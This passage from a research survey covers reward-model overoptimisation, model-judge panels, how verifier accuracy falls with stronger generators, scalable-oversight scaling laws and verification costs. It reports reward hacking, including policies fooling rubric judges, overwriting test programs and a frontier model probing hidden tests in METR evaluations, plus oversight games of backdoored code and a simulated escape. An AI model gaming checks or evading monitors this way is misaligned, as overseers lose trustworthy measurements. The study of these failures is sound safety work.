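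Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimise against, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random share *p* of all responses relevant. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and can move the policy at most *K* nats away from a starting policy that knows nothing about rewards. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

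gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first half of the proof limits how much a policy can gain by moving *K* nats from the starting policy. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality in information theory, a policy *K* nats away can gain at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 on average, for any positive number *t*. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

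The second half limits what *M* comparisons can reveal. They involve at most 2*M* different responses, and choosing any other response gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. At most about 2*pM* of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of these could gain no more on average than the expected maximum of that many normal variables, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). (The 1 allows for choosing a response that isn't in the data.) Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the bound. Noisy labels can't raise it, because the second limit already assumes perfect knowledge of the compared responses.

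Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, so *p* is 0.001. Then 2*pM* is 600, and log(601) is about 6.4. The bound rises until the policy is 6.4 nats from the start, which is about best-of-1,600, and then stays at 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.2σ, and the policy could reach it only by moving at least 8.7 nats, or about best-of-16,000. The value of *p* is an assumption, though, and it affects the bound as much as the number of comparisons does. If *p* were 0.01, 300,000 comparisons would also give 4.2σ.

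A developer may not get close to these limits. Aouad and colleagues prove that some datasets and proxies come within a constant factor of the bound. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2*M*) responses, which reveals their full ranking if the labels are exact. However, the proof requires *p*√(2*M*) to be at least 4, and it is only about 0.8 in the example, so 3.6σ is an upper bound that nobody has shown to be attainable.

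The bound also differs from Gao and colleagues' curves in that it flattens rather than falls. Nothing in the proof makes the true reward decline once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*). The proxy in the construction gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so optimising harder against it never lowers the true reward on average. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with log(*pM*) because, they argue, a larger budget risks overoptimisation. That risk comes from the flaws of real proxies, which the theory does not model.

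They tested how the gain depends on *M* using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. They also tried "tilting", which gives more weight to responses with higher proxy scores and imitates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

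They then fitted four curves to the peaks from ten values of *M*. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-N, *R*² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.992 for √(log *M*), 0.990 for log *M*, 0.803 for √*M* and 0.571 for *M*. This is strong evidence that the returns to more data diminish steeply, but it hardly distinguishes between the first two curves. With a third of the labels reversed, log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log *M*), at 0.954 against 0.951. Neither this difference nor the one with exact labels was statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log *M*) did fit significantly better than log *M*, though by a small margin. With the largest proxy and tilting, for example, *R*² was 0.970 against 0.963.

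The two curves are hard to tell apart because log *M* only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is almost a straight line when plotted against log *M*. They also give similar forecasts. With ten times more data, the peak would rise by 30% of the improvement measured so far under the square root, and by 37% under the plain logarithm.

The experiment has other limits. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may therefore come from the variety of prompts. The researchers also didn't train a policy, since tilting only reweights responses they had already sampled. Finally, the gold scores weren't normally distributed. For the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, very high scores were rarer than the theory assumes, which would make large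 gains harder to achieve.

### A panel of models as the gold standard

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three models where Gao and colleagues used one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score each response against a rubric. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

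Gupta and Joshi's error rates for a weak judge on medical and science rubrics come from this study. On the medical rubrics, the judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria, and the judge must have wrongly credited more than 10.3% of the unmet criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

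| Training judge | Medical: new credits that were wrong | Science: new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three sizes started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies got better scores from the panel. The effect therefore also occurs in larger policies, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

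Part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Once a policy has stopped improving, few of its new credits will be genuine, so the share that is wrong goes up even if the policy isn't finding new ways to fool the judge. Judging by the panel's scores, this seems to be some of what happened. The panel's average score roughly levelled off after step 250 rather than collapsing, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. In the medical run, the panel's average rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was 0.360 at step 450. In science, it went from 0.302 to 0.357 and then 0.353.

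Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar decline in another medical run, where the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The decline was much larger in that study's science run, where the gold score fell by 22 points.

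Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36%, the judge credited a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a match on general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

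They also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. At each checkpoint, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers measure the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. As the gap closes, the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. In the main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. This method can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it compares the policy only with its own attempts to satisfy that rubric.

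### When the gold standard shares the proxy's errors

In the riddle experiment, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. Going from best-of-10 to best-of-30,000 therefore improved the response by the gold score, although it replaced the right answer with a worse one. This is a single prompt, but the problem is general. The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels, so they tend to learn to overrate whatever the gold model overrates. If a policy exploits one of these shared errors, the result is counted as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

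Errors shared by the gold and proxy models tend to make optimisation look safer than it is. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, at least one of the models must be wrong about the new outputs. If both scores rise, the policy may be improving or may be exploiting a flaw the models share. Gold models are more useful for comparing proxies than for finding the value of N at which people would start to see worse answers. They can show, for instance, that a larger proxy withstands more optimisation.

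A panel helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much statistical evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a reward-model benchmark. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With error rates of about 8%, this means that when one judge was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time. Using different companies' models didn't help, as the average correlation between frontier judges from different providers was 0.42, against 0.40 among three Gemini models.

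Even a unanimous verdict from a panel of model judges can be weak evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel was no better than its best member. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes outperformed each individual judge, so the effective number of votes doesn't predict how accurate a panel's vote will be.

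Mahmoud and colleagues compared their own panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Unanimous panel verdicts scored about 80, and so did the strong training judge. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel is therefore closer to the experts than the weak judge is, but only by about five points, and it is no closer than the strong judge. It can't serve as an independent check on a judge that is as good as itself. (The experts may also disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the panel.)

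The panel's verdict also depends on whether it uses the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric. The 78.4% preference for the original model's responses, mentioned earlier, comes from the same three models judging overall quality without it. They rated the trained policy's responses as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The rubrics encouraged this, since 90% of their weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Whether true quality rose or fell in that run depends on which verdict is closer to what a patient or doctor would want, and a panel of models can't determine that.

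Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the errors that judges share. Those labels would need to cover the optimised policy's outputs, where shared errors matter most. The experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison labelled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that nobody had trained against any of these judges.

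## How verifier accuracy changes with more capable generators

A verifier can become less accurate when a developer switches to a more capable generator, even if nobody trains a policy against the verifier. The new generator makes fewer mistakes, but those it does make may be harder to detect. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the same verifier answers from generators of different strengths.

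### Why strong generators' mistakes get through

*Variation in Verification* tested 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier. The models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, 64 times each. The verifier received a problem and a solution but no reference answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

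On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of incorrect solutions from stronger generators in all three subject areas. Verifiers' acceptance rate for correct solutions changed much less. It was already above 70% for most pairs of models and approached 100% with the strongest generators.

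Problem difficulty does not seem to explain the drop, although strong generators tend to fail on harder problems. The researchers compared generators only on problems that every one of them got wrong at least once, and difficulty had a different effect. On harder problems, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions, but their ability to reject incorrect ones showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report a false negative rate of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solution is more likely to be wrong. Such mistakes occurred in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

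The kind of mistake a generator makes is a better explanation for the change in verifier accuracy. Weak generators contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or stop without giving an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 incorrect solutions for these three obvious kinds of error and found fewer of them as the generators improved. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so every later step looks right.

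Wrong answer keys may also contribute to the drop. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake, and so does the verifier's decision to accept it. But if Qwen2.5-72B rejects 5% of correct answers, about 80% of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes would have to be correct for wrong keys to explain the whole drop. That seems unlikely across eight mathematics benchmarks.

### How precision can hide the change

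Suppose a verifier rejects incorrect answers at the two measured rates and accepts 95% of correct answers from either generator. The weak generator is right 20% of the time and the strong one 50%.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32% | 83% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 45% | 89% |
| Precision | 43% | 53% |
| *J* | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Precision rises by ten points, so a developer who monitors only precision would conclude that the verifier works better with the strong generator. In fact it has almost stopped distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect of the verifier is easier to see in odds:

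odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds before checking × (share of correct answers accepted) / (false positive rate).

The verifier's acceptance roughly triples the odds that an answer from the weak generator is correct, but multiplies those odds by only 1.14 for the strong generator. Nearly all of the higher precision with the strong generator therefore comes from the generator's own accuracy. If the false positive rate had stayed at 32%, precision with the strong generator would have been 75%.

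The same verifier would also provide a weaker training signal for the strong generator. The signal would be about half of a perfect verifier's with the weak generator and about a fifth with the strong one, according to the *J*/σ formula of Rad and colleagues. This estimate assumes large groups and random errors.

*Variation in Verification* found a similar loss of benefit with stronger generators when it used verifiers to filter solutions. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, discarding the solutions that GPT-4o rejected helped weak and medium generators most. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards. Using a stronger verifier didn't solve the problem, since filtering with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised strong generators' accuracy by at most about ten points.

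### A smaller effect for code verifiers

Stronger generators made much less difference to accuracy in a test of code verifiers. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to judge programs without running them. Each test item had two to five programs that one generator had written for the same problem, and the verifier had to pick the only one that passed every test.

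All the training items came from weak generators, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and their wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They used stronger generators, such as Llama-3.1-70B, wrong programs that passed 70% to 90% of the tests, or misleading edits that made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. The table shows how often the verifiers trained with the best recipe picked the correct program. Guessing would score 32.1%.

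| Verifier | As in training | Stronger generators | Nearly correct programs | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14B | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

Verifiers scored about 5.2 points lower on average with stronger generators, a result Venkatkrishna and colleagues contrast with earlier reports. When the best 14B verifier ranked all the programs in a list, its rank correlation with the true order was 0.60 for both weaker and stronger generators.

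However, the design removed much of what makes strong generators difficult to check, because their wrong programs also had to pass fewer than half of the tests, which excluded near misses. Nearly correct programs from weak generators lowered the 14B verifier's accuracy by 21 points, about five times as much as stronger generators did. How close a mistake is to a correct answer therefore seems to matter more than which model made it. Stronger generators presumably produce more near misses in ordinary use, but none of the test sets included near misses from strong generators.

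The task was also easier in other ways. Every list contained one correct program, so the verifier only had to pick the best one. A verifier might manage that even if it would accept almost any plausible program when judging one at a time. The verifier had also been trained for the task, unlike the general-purpose models in *Variation in Verification*. The strong generators scored only 5 to 13 points higher than the weak ones on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The two studies are therefore compatible.

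### Modelling the gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the success of oversight as a function of how capable the two models are. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which does the overseeing, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. Each model gets a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and

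probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 9%.

The second part of the model relates a rating in one game, *E*, to general ability, *g*, for which the researchers use ratings from Chatbot Arena:

- *E* = *E*₁ if *g* is at most *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
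- *E* = *E*₂ if *g* is at least *g*₂.

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly. Above *g*₂, extra ability doesn't help, much as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the model's rating in the game.

If the Guard stays the same and the Houdini's general ability rises by Δ points within the sloping region, the odds of successful oversight are divided by 10^(αΔ/400). A 400-point improvement therefore divides the odds by ten if α is 1 and has no effect if α is 0. The fall from 68% to 17% in the share of mistakes the verifier rejected also divides the odds of rejection by about ten, although neither generator was trying to evade the verifier.

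The slopes differed a lot between the four games. In Debate, where two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company, had the same pattern. In Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden enemy, general ability improved detection more than deception.

In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another, the Guard, inspects the code. The attacker's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's barely rose. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than a weaker model's. Although these ratings made Backdoor Code look the most worrying, the attacker's steep rise reflects programming skill rather than a growing problem with detection.

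Engels and colleagues also consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The table gives their estimates for a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

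| Game | Estimated probability of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap is large, since people would prefer the stronger model's response about 91% of the time. The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. These estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that the steps are independent. The models behaved deceptively only because they were prompted to. The results are good evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, but weak evidence about the chance of success in any real system.

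The verifier's knowledge of the subject also matters, whatever the capability gap between generator and verifier. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged individual claims. Haiku accepted Sonnet's original answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct, about 30 points more than on the remaining questions. These figures imply that Haiku accepted just over half of the wrong answers, giving a *J* of only about 0.3. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 43% of GPT-5.4's answers, but 97.6% of those were correct, which implies a *J* of about 0.5.

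On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, some weaker pairs of models did much worse. Their accepted answers were no more likely to be correct than their rejected ones, and sometimes less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. Asking the stronger model to break its argument into small claims doesn't help much if the verifier can't tell whether the claims are true.

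### When a measurement depends on how cheating counts

How a verifier treats suspicious successes can determine the result of a frontier model's evaluation. METR (2026), which evaluates such models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed.

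| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In some attempts the model went after the scoring material itself, for instance by submitting code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

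The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so estimates in that range rest on very little data. The lowest estimate could also be too low if the model would have solved some of the tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

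METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. This fits the idea that more capable models find more flaws in their tests, but doesn't establish it. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Models may also differ in their tendency to exploit the flaws they find.

### Capability doesn't always lead to exploitation

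Several results suggest that exploitation does not increase steadily with capability. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which 13 frontier models used tools, were graded by scripts, and exploited flaws in the grading at rates between 0% and 22.3%. All 13 were highly capable, so something other than capability must explain much of the difference.

In another experiment in their survey, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its answers, but only two of eight models learned to cheat this way. The researchers then repeated the experiment with six models first trained to imitate example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Size made little difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study either, where the share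 of wrongly awarded credits rose by about the same amount for all three policy sizes.

Some ability is still necessary, because a policy can only exploit a flaw if it can produce the output that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a logic benchmark on which models took shortcuts more often when they reasoned for longer. But whether a model exploits flaws also seems to depend on its earlier training and the opportunities it gets.

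### What to report about a verifier

A verifier's error rates depend on the generator, so rates measured before training can become outdated. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers measure both error rates at the start and end of training, each time on the policy's current outputs. Reporting *J* with a confidence interval is an acceptable alternative. Researchers should also report an "oracle" reward beside the training reward, which is a score from a more trustworthy source that estimates whether the policy is really improving.

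Their protocol also includes reporting the verifier's version and settings, reporting the results of deliberate attacks on model judges, and repeating training runs. They recommend testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence depends heavily on that family.

Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the case for remeasuring verifier error rates is still partly a hypothesis. The main evidence that these rates shift comes from *Variation in Verification*, which compared different generators rather than following one policy through training, and gave its verifiers no reference answers. A verifier with correct reference answers may be affected much less, because it can ignore how convincing a solution looks.

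Measuring the verifier's false positive rate is likely to require more labelling at the end of training than at the start. Estimating a rate of 32% to within about 6.5 points takes around 200 incorrect outputs. Researchers can find that many by labelling 250 outputs if the policy is wrong 80% of the time at the start, but they need to label about 4,000 if it is wrong only 5% of the time at the end. Labellers also have to recognise the policy's remaining mistakes, which may be the ones that look most like correct answers.

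## What verification costs and what more of it buys

A developer spends time or money building a verifier, running it, waiting for its verdicts and auditing it. A human expert needs little setup but charges for every verdict. An answer checker costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write the answer key first.

### Where the costs arise

For software tasks, much of the work of verification happens before any solution is judged. *The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that splits a merged GitHub change into the fix and its tests, restores the project to its state before the change, and builds a container (a packaged copy of the software the project needs) where a script can run the tests. A building agent repairs scripts that don't work. Automation is possible partly because the project's maintainers had already written the tests.

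Auditing the tasks takes more work. The Qwen Team's quality judge took 24 to 37 turns per task on average, and the team used a majority of three or five votes. People are slower, and the 404 engineer-hours spent on SWE-bench Pro come to about 33 minutes for each of its 731 tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total, but the loop only had to close known loopholes, while the engineers were presumably looking for any fault. An audit can also show which repairs are worth making. In another study in the survey, an audit of 16 samples per task identified the test suites that most often accepted incorrect programs, and repairing the worst 18 removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

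An audit of a verifier may not hold for a stronger policy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that the false positive rate of the original HumanEval tests ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B to 31% for programs by GPT-4o. Reward models may need only a new threshold, an option that ordinary tests lack. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators on MATH-500. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed.

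How much compute a model judge adds depends on what it is judging. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the model Nemotron 3 Ultra used about 25.2 million tokens to make eight attempts at a SWE-bench Verified task. Having a model judge all eight finished attempts added 0.3 to 0.8 million tokens, or 1% to 3%. For short answers to mathematics and science questions, however, Iyengar counts one judge call as using as much compute as generating one answer, so judging each answer nine times takes the total to ten times the compute of generating it alone.

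### How early and how often verdicts arrive

Wan and colleagues define a verifier's availability to include how early it gives a verdict and how often it can be queried. In robotics, a program can check whether a plan is physically possible before the robot moves, but a check of the final state has to wait until the robot has finished.

A human supervisor can take over just before a robot makes a mistake, which prevents the damage and provides a corrected example for training. But the supervisor has to watch all the time. A system called ThriftyDAgger instead requests help when the situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a set limit on human help. The supervisor no longer has to watch constantly, but no help arrives if the system fails to detect one of these situations.

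Another method, reward sketching, produces many verdicts from a little human work. A person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show its progress at each moment. A small set of these curves trains a reward model, which then scores every moment of a much larger collection. The accuracy of these scores depends on how well the reward model handles recordings unlike those the person saw.

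Verifying more often can also do harm. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) observe in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in a learned verifier of partial outputs can build up and cause catastrophic failures in standard methods of generating text. For example, if a verifier has a 2% chance of making a correct solution go wrong at each step, only 36% of correct solutions will still be correct after 50 steps.

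As a compromise, developers can mix occasional trusted verdicts with frequent ones that are easier to obtain. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues tested this. With a perfect verifier at every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. The choice of which problems to label also matters. In a study of policies trained on their own majority answers, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

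### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Large model judges can correct the mistakes of rule-based answer checkers, but Xu and colleagues consider them too slow and expensive to use throughout training. Early in one of their training runs, the rule-based checker marked all eight attempts wrong on about half the problems, while large models did so on only 35%. The checker's mistakes therefore kept the policy from learning anything from about 15% of the problems.

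TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks an answer only when the rules reject it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues combined rules with a model in the same way, which improved their policy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The difference in overhead may come from how much text each model writes before giving its verdict.

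A second verifier that reviews only rejections can add acceptances but can't remove any. It suits rule-based mathematics checkers, which rarely accept a wrong answer, but wouldn't help with a test suite that accepts wrong programs. Even in mathematics, the second verifier has to be fairly strict. If the model judge with 33.6% false positives reviewed rejections from the rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, the judge would see every incorrect answer and accept a third of them. Even if it also recovered every correct answer that the rules had missed, *J* would fall from 0.90 to 0.66. The judge could improve *J* only if its false positive rate were below 10.4%. TinyV's false positive rate is unreported, so the only evidence that it is low enough is TinyV's gain in accuracy.

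Cai and colleagues' method rechecks fewer answers. It sends about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small verifier to estimate the false negative rate, then corrects the training signal accordingly. With real verifiers, this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone. The correction assumes that errors are random, and it failed on answer keys whose mistakes matched the model's own, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

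Discriminative verifiers save time by giving a score directly instead of writing out their reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds them more practical than reasoning verifiers on realistic budgets. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds them much harder to fool, so saving time doesn't always reduce robustness. However, a more accurate verifier may not improve the policy much. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, although far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points.

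For software, developers can avoid running containers by having a model judge a patch without executing it. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) reports 72.2% accuracy for one such verifier, R4P. If it is equally accurate on good and bad patches, its *J* is only about 0.44. Such verifiers may be more useful alongside tests than in place of them. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), selecting patches with either tests or a non-executing model levelled off at 42% to 43% on SWE-bench Verified, but combining them reached 51%. The tests often couldn't distinguish between candidates, while things other than the patch, such as the agent's stated reasoning, could influence the model's judgment.

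Sometimes it is worth using more resources for each verdict. When a judge only inspects a web page's source code, a policy may be able to raise its score by writing longer code. The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge that opens the page in a live browser and uses it as a visitor might. The team reports that this judge resists the length exploit because it scores what the page does. It can still miss faults in parts of the page that it doesn't test.

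### Predicting the verdict before the work is finished

Judging a coding agent's attempt takes much less compute than producing it, so the larger saving comes from stopping bad attempts early. Yao and colleagues pause a group of attempts after a fixed number of turns. A model writes a rubric for that task and stage, with criteria such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug, and scores the unfinished attempts against it. The agent then continues only the most promising ones.

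The table shows results for Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, chosen at random | 3.15 million | 58.6% |
| Early judging, in rounds of 20 turns | 3.96 million | 64.8% |
| Early judging, in rounds of 60 turns | 9.14 million | 67.6% |
| Eight finished attempts, best model judge | 25.95 million | 63.4% |
| Eight finished attempts, perfect choice | 25.19 million | 76.2% |

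Early judging in rounds of 20 turns used only a quarter more tokens than a single attempt and did better than the best judge choosing among eight finished attempts. This may be partly because early judging directs the remaining work, while a judge of finished attempts can only choose among them. The saving was much smaller with Qwen 3.6 27B, where early judging needed 74% as many tokens to match the best judge of finished attempts.

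Yao and colleagues also used early scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for a policy trained on complete attempts, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That saving doesn't include the rubrics, which the developer must also pay for and which a stronger model prepared beforehand from finished attempts and their test results. Early scores agreed with test results on how to rank a pair of attempts only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is a little surprising that such a weak signal trained a comparable policy, and nobody has shown that it would hold up under much longer training.

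### Why more samples can't replace a better verifier

When 2% of a generator's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones has a precision of only 28%, meaning that 28% of the answers it accepts are correct. A developer who samples until the verifier accepts an answer can't raise this rate by increasing the sampling budget.

Iyengar gives the general formula. If *a* is the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted at all, then the chance of submitting a correct answer after *N* samples is

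(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the verifier's precision, which doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the *N* answers, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The formula assumes that the developer picks at random among the accepted answers and submits nothing if there are none.

| Samples | At least one is correct | The submitted answer is correct |
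|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 64% | 27% |
| 100 | 87% | 28% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 28% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would think 100 samples had nearly solved the problem. Majority voting can stop improving in the same way. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH benchmark problems, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was correct for only about 43%.

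Reducing false positives raises the ceiling most effectively. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would raise the ceiling from 28% to 44%, about as much as doubling the generator's accuracy would. Accepting every correct answer instead of 95% of them would raise it to only 29%.

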